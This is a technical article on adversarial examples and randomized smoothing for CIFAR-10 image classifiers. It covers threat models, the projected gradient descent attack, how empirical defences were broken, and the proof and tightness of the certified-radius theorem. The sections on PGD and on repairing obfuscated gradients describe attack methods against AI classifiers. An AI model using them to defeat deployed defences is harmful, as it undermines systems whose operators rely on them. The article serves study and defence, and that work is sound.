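# Randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10: certified robustness and targeted attacks

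## Adversarial perturbations, CIFAR-10 and two kinds of defence

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Randomized smoothing defends against these perturbations by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change it.

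The name "adversarial examples" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$, fixed a wrong label $l$ in advance, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ return that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x+r \le 1.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large neural network, but they found approximate solutions with an off-the-shelf optimiser. For every network they studied and every image, this produced a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. Random noise does much less damage. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.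 Crafted changes with a standard deviation of only around 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

So the errors lie in directions that random testing almost never hits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs, where a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who searches for failures deliberately.

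### CIFAR-10 and the size of a perturbation

Much of the work on smoothing uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes don't overlap, and pickup trucks are excluded from both the automobile and truck classes. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

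Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. The files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1 and one step on the original scale is about 0.004. A perturbation δ is then a list of 3,072 small numbers, and there are two common ways to measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

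The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. For an image with 3,072 values the two are tied together by

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{3072}\,\|\delta\|_\infty \approx 55.4\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

A common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The largest ℓ2 norm an attacker can produce within this budget is √3,072 × 0.0314, or about 1.74, by shifting all 3,072 values by the full 8/255.

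In the other direction, an ℓ2 guarantee covers a much smaller ℓ∞ radius. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or every value by about 0.009. A guarantee at ℓ2 radius 0.5 therefore covers only ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2.3/255, and covering the whole 8/255 budget would take a radius of 1.74. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one value by 255 steps, a hundred values by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

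ℓ2 distances from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some papers scale them differently. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared pixel differences by the number of pixels before taking the square root. Their typical MNIST distortion of 0.06, on a 784-pixel image, is therefore an ordinary ℓ2 norm of about 1.7.

Neither norm matches human perception very well. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend using it, arguing that a classifier that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail realistic ones too.

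### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model is the list of assumptions about an attacker under which a defence should hold. It covers the attacker's budget, knowledge and goals.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its architecture, its weights and how the defence works. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may have only the answers to a limited number of queries. Such an attacker can still train a substitute network, attack it, and hope that the same perturbation fools the original classifier. Most evaluations assume white-box access, because robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues also cite the rule from cryptography that security shouldn't depend on keeping an algorithm secret. They allow one exception that matters for smoothing, which is that a defence may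 draw fresh random numbers each time it runs. The attacker then knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draws.

An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants one chosen beforehand, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how much the choice of target matters. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, their targeted ℓ2 attack succeeded every time against an undefended network. The mean ℓ2 distance from the original image was 0.33 for a target picked at random among the wrong labels, 0.17 for each image's easiest target and 0.51 for its hardest. The distance for the easiest target is close to what an untargeted attacker gets.

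These changes are very small. An ℓ2 distance of 0.33, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the classifier's loss, a number $L(x, y)$ that is large when the classifier's output fits the label $y$ badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. The attack runs as follows:

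1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed point. Then return to step 2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the ℓ∞ version as

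$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the projection in step 4. The sign function makes every value move by the same amount. For an ℓ2 budget ε the attacker divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking signs, and projects by shrinking any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. In both cases pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. A targeted attacker puts the desired label in place of $y$ and steps downhill, so that the loss for that label falls.

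PGD isn't guaranteed to find the best perturbation, because the loss has many local peaks and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The peaks were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

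### Empirical defences and why they kept failing

Cohen and colleagues divide defences into empirical ones, which seem to withstand the known attacks, and certified ones, which come with a proof of robustness. The evidence for an empirical defence is that past attacks on it have failed, but a stronger attack may still succeed.

Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first one. In early tests, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, each of which succeeded on 100% of images.

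Two years later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven of them relied on making the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless to attacks like PGD. Adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker could find them by repairing the gradient, for example by averaging over many draws where it was random. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven were CIFAR-10 defences, and the attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%.

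Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen more published defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with attacks adapted to their own defence. Careless testing therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the failures. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of evaluation. That seems to me the more worrying result, since it leaves no standard test for new defences.

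*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and attacks that break them. Adversarial training, which trains the network on PGD examples, is the main empirical defence to have survived, though it reduces accuracy on clean images.

The cycle stems from an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe. An attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Experiments cannot show this, but a proof can, at least for a stated set of perturbations.

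### What a certificate proves

A certified defence supplies, for a given image, a guarantee that the predicted label stays the same for every perturbation in some set, often an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. It makes no difference how the attacker searches, or whether anyone has invented the attack yet. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, presented their certificate as a way to end the arms race. Their argument concerns the margin, the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, which an attacker must push above zero:

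$$\text{margin under any attack} \;\le\; \text{margin under the best attack} \;\le\; \text{computable bound}.$$

The middle term takes too long to compute, but if the bound on the right is below zero, the middle term must be too, and no attack can succeed. For a small MNIST network with 4.2% error on clean digits, they proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

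That network had one hidden layer, and larger networks were generally harder to certify. Exact methods, which give a definite answer for every image, had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations when Cohen and colleagues reviewed them in 2019. Conservative methods work on larger networks but sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe. Randomized smoothing avoids the size limit because its guarantee depends only on how often the network returns each label under noise, which can be estimated by sampling for a network of any size.

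*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* objects that randomized smoothing takes a lot of computation and that its certified radii are typically smaller than imperceptible perturbations. The second objection is fair if the aim is to cover every change a person would overlook. Still, a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 exceeds the mean distance of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to make an undefended network predict a randomly chosen label.

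### Two bounds on robust accuracy

True robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Attacks and certificates approach it from opposite sides. When an attacker finds a perturbation that changes a correct label, that image is definitely not robust. When the attacker fails, the image may be robust or the attack may be weak, so the accuracy that remains after an attack can only be too high. A certificate errs the other way, since an image without one may still be safe. Hence

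$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 test images have a certificate at some radius and 7,000 survive an attack at the same radius. True robust accuracy is then between 50% and 70%, and the status of 2,000 images is unknown.

How loose the upper bound can be is clear from the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues. They attacked one adversarially trained network in several ways, always with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

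| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD computed on a copy trained only on clean images, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| PGD computed on an independently trained copy, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| One gradient step, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. A researcher who had run only the weakest attack would have reported 86% robust accuracy, when the true figure is at most 45.8%.

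The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy occasionally meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact method on an MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others, so the classifier's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

The comparison is valid only if both figures refer to the same classifier, norm, radius and images. For example, an attack that succeeds at ℓ2 distance 2 does not contradict a certificate at 0.5. The number of images also matters. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports CIFAR-10 upper bounds for the first 500 test images, and an accuracy near 50% on 500 images has a standard error of about two percentage points.

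A failed targeted attack tests only one of the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10. An attacker who cannot get a frog classified as a truck might find it much easier to get it classified as a cat. A low targeted success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but each success shows that the model is vulnerable as conclusively as an untargeted success does.

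## The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Randomized smoothing doesn't certify a neural network directly but a second classifier built from it. It starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier $f$, which takes an image and returns one label. From $f$ it builds the smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random noise disturbs the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

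Here $c$ runs over the possible labels. On CIFAR-10, the noise ε consists of 3,072 random numbers, one for each colour value, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The identity matrix $I$ means that the noise is independent and equally strong across these values. σ is the same for every image. If two labels tie for first place, the definition doesn't specify which one $g$ returns.

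Although its definition involves noise, $g$ is deterministic, because the probability that $f$ returns "frog" for a noisy copy of a given image is a fixed number. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural network, so in practice the defender estimates it by sampling. The theory below uses the exact probabilities.

The base classifier divides the space of all images into regions, one for each label. The noisy copies of $x$ form a round cloud centred on $x$, and $g$ returns the label whose region contains the largest share of the cloud. If $x$ shifts slightly, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the shares can change only gradually, however irregular the regions' boundaries are.

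The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25 its typical ℓ2 length is 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, while the certified perturbations are mostly shorter than 1. The noise is this long only because it is spread over 3,072 dimensions. The size of the guarantee depends on the standard deviation in any single direction, including the one the attacker picks, which is just 0.25. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial ones. This intuition is fair but incomplete, because it would seem to imply protection against perturbations of length 5 or 10 as well.

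### The radius theorem

Suppose that $f$ returns the label $c_A$ for at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and returns no other label for more than a share $p_B$, with $p_A \ge p_B$. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that

$$g(x+\delta)=c_A \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2<R, \qquad R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z, the number of standard deviations above the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. Probabilities below one half give negative values, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

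A defender who knows only $p_A$ can set $p_B = 1-p_A$, since all the other labels together cannot have more than that. The formula then shrinks to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

which is positive whenever $p_A$ is above one half. With σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The theorem holds for any $f$, even one that gives random answers. This matters because nobody knows which regularity conditions, if any, modern networks satisfy. The formula also doesn't depend on the number of pixels. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, though in practice more noise makes images harder to classify and so lowers $p_A$. As $p_A$ approaches 1, the radius grows without limit. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach every part of image space, so a share of exactly 1 would mean that $f$ returns $c_A$ almost everywhere, and no perturbation could change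 the vote.

Because $p_A$ can be a lower bound and $p_B$ an upper bound, the defender can use estimates with a known margin of error instead of exact shares.

### Proof for two labels

The central step of the proof also shows why the radius cannot be improved. The proof considers two labels, $c_A$ and $c_B$, with $p_A$ above one half, and a fixed perturbation δ. Noisy copies of the original image follow the distribution $X=\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)$, and noisy copies of the attacked image follow $Y=\mathcal{N}(x+\delta,\sigma^2 I)$, the same distribution shifted by δ. The smoothed classifier keeps its label if $f$ returns $c_A$ with probability above one half under $Y$.

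The defender knows only that $f$ returns $c_A$ with probability at least $p_A$ under $X$. Many classifiers meet this condition, so the proof uses the one that returns $c_A$ least often under $Y$. If even this classifier returns $c_A$ more than half the time after the attack, $f$ must do so too.

Choosing this classifier means choosing a region of image space to label $c_A$. The region must hold a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, and it should hold as little as possible of the shifted one. The best points to include are therefore those where the shifted cloud is thin relative to the original. Writing $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ for the two densities, the ratio at a point $z$ is

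$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The only part that varies with $z$ is $\delta^T(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. The ratio is lowest for points far behind $x$ and rises steadily towards the attacked image. So the region should start from the back and extend forward until it holds a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The result is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

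$$S=\big\{z:\ \delta^T(z-x)\le \sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big\}.$$

A classifier that returns $c_A$ inside $S$ and $c_B$ outside it is linear. This is the worst-case classifier, usually written $f^*$.

It remains to check that no other classifier gives $c_A$ a smaller share of $Y$. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that $f$ returns $c_A$ at the point $z$. For an ordinary network this is always 0 or 1. Let $t$ be the density ratio on the boundary of $S$, so that $\mu_Y\le t\mu_X$ inside $S$ and $\mu_Y>t\mu_X$ outside it. Then

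$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=c_A)-\mathbb{P}(Y\in S)&=\int_{S^c}h\,\mu_Y\,dz-\int_{S}(1-h)\,\mu_Y\,dz\\&\ge t\left[\int_{S^c}h\,\mu_X\,dz-\int_{S}(1-h)\,\mu_X\,dz\right]\\&=t\,\big[\mathbb{P}(f(X)=c_A)-\mathbb{P}(X\in S)\big]\ \ge\ 0.\end{aligned}$$

Points in both regions cancel, so the first line counts only the points outside $S$ that $f$ labels $c_A$, minus the points inside $S$ that it doesn't. The second line uses the two inequalities for the ratio to replace one density with the other. The last expression cannot be negative, because $f$ returns $c_A$ for at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud and $S$ contains exactly $p_A$ of it.

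This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. The lemma applies when someone sees one sample and has to decide which of two distributions it came from. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the most reliable rule sets a threshold on the ratio of the two densities. If an adversarial perturbation changes the vote, then the label that $f$ returns is informative about whether a noisy image came from the original cloud or the shifted one. The lemma limits how informative any such label can be when the clouds overlap.

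The radius now follows from a calculation in one dimension. Measured along the direction of the attack, the original cloud is a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation σ, and the boundary of $S$ sits at σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The shifted cloud has the same width but its centre is at ‖δ‖. The share of the shifted cloud that lies behind the boundary is therefore

$$\mathbb{P}(Y\in S)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

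Since Φ exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive, $c_A$ keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The size of the image does not appear in the formula because the two noise distributions are identical in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to δ.

The formula also gives the smallest possible share of the vote at every distance, including distances beyond the radius. For σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.9:

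| ℓ2 distance from the image | Guaranteed share of the vote for the original label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24% |

At distance 0.5, the guarantee is only about 24% of the vote, so another label could receive the remaining 76%. The theorem doesn't show whether any perturbation of that length has this effect on a given network.

### More than two labels

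With ten labels the original one can win with less than half the vote, so the proof has to keep track of a rival. Fix one rival label $c_B$. In the worst case, $f$ returns $c_A$ in the half-space farthest behind $x$ and $c_B$ in the half-space farthest ahead, in the direction of the attack. The same Neyman–Pearson argument, applied once to each label, bounds both shares after the attack:

$$\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=c_A)\ge\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mathbb{P}(f(Y)=c_B)\le\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

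The label $c_A$ remains the most probable class as long as the first bound exceeds the second. Because Φ is increasing, this holds when the argument of Φ in the first bound exceeds the argument in the second. Solving this inequality for ‖δ‖ gives the radius in the theorem.

Knowing the rival's share can enlarge the radius. If $p_A$ is 0.9 and the strongest rival has 0.05 instead of the remaining 0.1, the radius at σ = 0.25 grows from 0.32 to about 0.37. The difference matters more when the winner has no majority. With $p_A$ = 0.45 and $p_B$ = 0.30, the simple formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives no certified radius, while the full one gives a radius of about 0.05. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, point out that implementations generally give up this gain by setting $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, even where the paper states its guarantee for both $p_A$ and $p_B$.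 Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, explain that the sharper version is hard to estimate from samples when there are many labels.

### The same result as a limit on how fast the vote can change

The radius can also be derived in a second way, which I find easier to remember. Cohen and colleagues credit this derivation to two later papers, one by Salman and colleagues and one by Levine and colleagues. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) gives it in full.

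Let $h$ be any function that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over the noisy copies of $x$. Then for every perturbation δ,

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)\le \hat h(x+\delta)\le\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The half-space argument proves both inequalities. The left one is the bound for $c_A$ above, and the right one is the bound for its rival. Applying Φ⁻¹ throughout shows that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of ℓ2 distance. The original $h$ may jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring images, but averaging it over Gaussian noise and applying Φ⁻¹ gives a function whose rate of change has the same bound everywhere.

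To recover the theorem, let $h$ be 1 where $f$ returns a given label and 0 elsewhere, so that $\hat h$ is that label's share of the vote. As the image moves, Φ⁻¹ of the top label's share falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and Φ⁻¹ of its rival's share rises by at most 1/σ. The gap between these two values closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, so it cannot close before the distance reaches σ/2 times its initial size, which explains the factor ½ in the formula. In the example the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the gap is 2.56. With σ = 0.25 it closes at a rate of at most 8, and the radius is again 2.56/8 = 0.32.

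The Φ⁻¹ scale gives a larger certified radius than the ordinary probability scale because it takes into account that a vote share of 99.9% is much harder to shift than a share of 60%. On the probability scale, the share can change by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance, which is the steepest slope of the normal cumulative distribution function with standard deviation σ. But the slope is that steep only near an even split. A certificate based on this slope alone would give a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.32 in the example, and could never exceed about 1.25σ, even for a unanimous vote.

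This version also covers a classifier that averages the network's scores for each label instead of counting votes. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Kaur and colleagues call this soft smoothing, and the counting of votes hard smoothing. The radius formula is the same for both, except that soft smoothing uses average scores in place of vote shares. They noted in 2019 that no paper had yet studied soft smoothing as a certified defence, though one had used it as a stand-in for hard smoothing when attacking the latter. Scores are useful to an attacker because they have gradients, which votes lack.

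### How tight the radius is

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can enlarge the radius without further information about $f$. If $p_A+p_B\le 1$, then for every perturbation $\delta$ longer than $R$, there is a base classifier that has exactly the shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ at $x$ but whose smoothed version does not return $c_A$ at $x+\delta$. The condition does not restrict the result, because a defender with a larger $p_B$ could replace it with $1-p_A$ and get a larger radius.

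The proof reuses the worst-case classifier, which assigns $c_A$ to the half-space behind $x$ that holds a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, $c_B$ to the half-space ahead that holds a share $p_B$, and other labels to the slab in between. For this classifier, the two bounds on the shares after the attack are exact, so $c_B$ gets more votes than $c_A$ once the attack moves $x$ farther than $R$.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Let $f$ return the sign of $w^Tx+b$, so that the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w^Tx+b|/\|w\|$. Gaussian noise centred at $x$ has more than half its mass on the same side of the boundary as $x$, so $g$ returns the same labels as $f$. The winning label's share of the vote is Φ applied to the distance divided by σ, and the radius formula turns this back into the distance, whatever σ is. The certificate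 is therefore tight, because some perturbation just beyond the radius always changes the label. It also follows that smoothing adds no robustness to a linear classifier. Any improvement has to come from smoothing out irregularities in the boundary, or from training $f$ to cope with noise.

For each δ beyond the certified radius $R$, the tightness theorem gives a classifier that fails at that δ. This classifier changes with the direction of δ, so the theorem does not show that a given network fails just beyond its certified radius. If the boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, $x$ can move any distance in the opposite direction without a change of label. A real network has one fixed set of regions with curved boundaries, and its label may stay the same well past $R$ in every direction.

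Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a network smoothed at σ = 0.25. For each image that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius $R$, they searched for adversarial examples using a form of PGD that averages gradients over noise. They found one within 1.5$R$ for 17% of the images and within 2$R$ for 53%. If the base classifier had been linear, an ideal attack would have succeeded every time just beyond $R$. For about half the images, then, the true radius is less than twice the certified one, which leaves fairly little room for improvement. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for the other 47%, so the experiment doesn't show how large their true radii are.

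Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, criticize the certificate because it uses only one number about $f$, the share of one label under one noise distribution, and takes the worst case over every classifier with the same share. It therefore ignores the curvature of the boundary. They calculated how much this weakens the guarantee for some artificial boundaries, using noise that is uniform over a ball of radius $r$. When the region of the wrong label is a very narrow cone that touches $x$, the true share of the correct label stays close to 1 under any small attack, but the guaranteed share falls towards 0 as the number of dimensions grows.

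This collapse is partly due to keeping $r$ fixed as dimensions are added, which makes the noise in each direction shrink roughly as $r/\sqrt{d}$. That is comparable to letting σ go to zero, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, where the formula doesn't depend on dimension. The point about curvature still applies, because a flat boundary is also the worst case for Gaussian noise.

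Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for the effect in real networks. They proved that wherever the uniform-noise certificate is the best possible, the correct label's share must fall as the noise ball gets slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, they took three networks trained with uniform noise, enlarged the noise radius by 0.05, and counted the images whose share rose. The share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificate is too small for those images. The test doesn't measure the size of the shortfall, which could be slight for many of them.

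They propose measuring the label shares of $f$ under several noise distributions and taking the worst case only over classifiers that match all the measurements. The extra noise serves only for certification and doesn't change $g$, so accuracy is unaffected. With enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true value. However, the number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension, so the result is only theoretical at 3,072 dimensions. Prior knowledge about $f$ can also narrow the set of classifiers considered. Lee and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees for decision trees by taking the worst case over trees alone.

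### Earlier bounds on the same classifier

Before the theorem, Cao and Gong in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2018 proposed similar schemes for voting over noisy copies as empirical defences. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof of robustness for such a scheme, which they called PixelDP. DP stands for differential privacy, which limits how much the output of a randomised computation may reveal about any one person's data by requiring that a small change in the input changes the probability of each output only slightly. The same requirement can limit the effect of an adversarial perturbation on a noisy classifier, since the perturbation is also a small change in the input.

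Cohen and colleagues rederive this bound in their own notation. Standard results on Gaussian noise give, for a number β between 0 and 1 and a small γ,

$$\mathbb{P}(f(X)=c_A)\le e^{\beta}\,\mathbb{P}(f(Y)=c_A)+\gamma,$$

and the same inequality with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged for the rival label. Together they imply that $c_A$ keeps its lead if

$$p_A>e^{2\beta}p_B+\gamma\,(1+e^{\beta}), \qquad \gamma=1.25\exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\beta^2}{2\|\delta\|^2}\right).$$

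Solving for ‖δ‖ and choosing the best β gives a radius of about 0.10 when $p_A$ = 0.9, $p_B$ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25. This is less than a third of the 0.32 that the tight theorem gives for the same values. The privacy inequalities are valid for Gaussian noise but loose, and the argument uses them twice.

Li and colleagues then proved a stronger bound using the Rényi divergence, a measure from information theory that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For the two Gaussian clouds, it is proportional to ‖δ‖²/σ². Passing both clouds through $f$ cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the two distributions of labels can be no larger than this. If this limit is small enough compared with the lead of $c_A$, the top label cannot change. Cohen and colleagues describe their own tight radii as much larger than Lecuyer's and moderately larger than Li's.

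All three bounds apply to the same smoothed classifier, so its accuracy and true robustness stayed the same while the certified radius grew with each new proof. The third bound is tight, so no proof can certify a larger radius for Gaussian noise using only the label shares. Any further gains have to come from better base classifiers or from more information about them.

The looser methods are still useful elsewhere. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies training procedures against an attacker who may have tampered with both the training data and the test image. The defence mixes random subsampling with several kinds of noise, which makes the density ratios too complicated for a direct Neyman–Pearson argument, so the proof uses divergence measures instead.

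### Other noise and other norms

The guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball because the density of the Gaussian noise at a point depends only on the point's ℓ2 distance from the centre. The worst-case share after an attack therefore depends only on the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. By the tightness result, this ball is exactly the set of perturbations that a defender can certify from the label shares alone.

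The rest of the argument also works for other noise distributions. Lee and colleagues give a general method. It divides the space into regions where the ratio of the original density to the shifted one is constant, sorts them from the highest ratio to the lowest, and assigns $c_A$ to regions in that order until their total probability under the original density reaches $p_A$. For Gaussian noise, these regions are thin slabs perpendicular to δ, and the method reproduces the half-space.

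With uniform noise, for example, the noise in each colour value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −γ and γ. The noisy copies then fill a cube around $x$, and an attack shifts the cube. In the worst case, $f$ returns $c_A$ everywhere in the part of the cube left behind and nowhere in the part gained. The guaranteed share is then $p_A$ minus the fraction of the cube left behind, and it has to stay above one half. If the attacker changes one value by $r$, the lost fraction is $r/2\gamma$, so the defence holds for $r<\gamma(2p_A-1)$. This limit is also the certified radius in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values.

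An ℓ∞ attacker may shift every value by $r$ at once, so the overlap of the cubes is $(1-r/2\gamma)^d$ and the radius is $2\gamma\big(1-(1.5-p_A)^{1/d}\big)$. With 3,072 values, a $p_A$ of 0.9, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each value, the radius is about 0.00014, or 0.04 of a single step on the scale from 0 to 255. Gaussian noise with the same $p_A$ and standard deviation gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 and hence an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0058, about 1.5 steps. This is about forty times the radius that the cube gives, even though the ℓ∞ ball is itself a cube.

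Yang and colleagues developed a theory that covers many kinds of noise at once. For an ℓ1 attacker and independent noise in each value, they found a tight formula for a broad family of distributions: the radius is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the noise in one value, evaluated at $p_A$. One value is enough because the attacker's best plan is to spend the whole ℓ1 budget on it. The formula covers Gaussian and uniform noise, and also Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 0.25 in each case, the ℓ1 radii are:

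| Noise | $p_A$ = 0.9 | $p_A$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gaussian | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Laplace | 0.28 | 0.69 |

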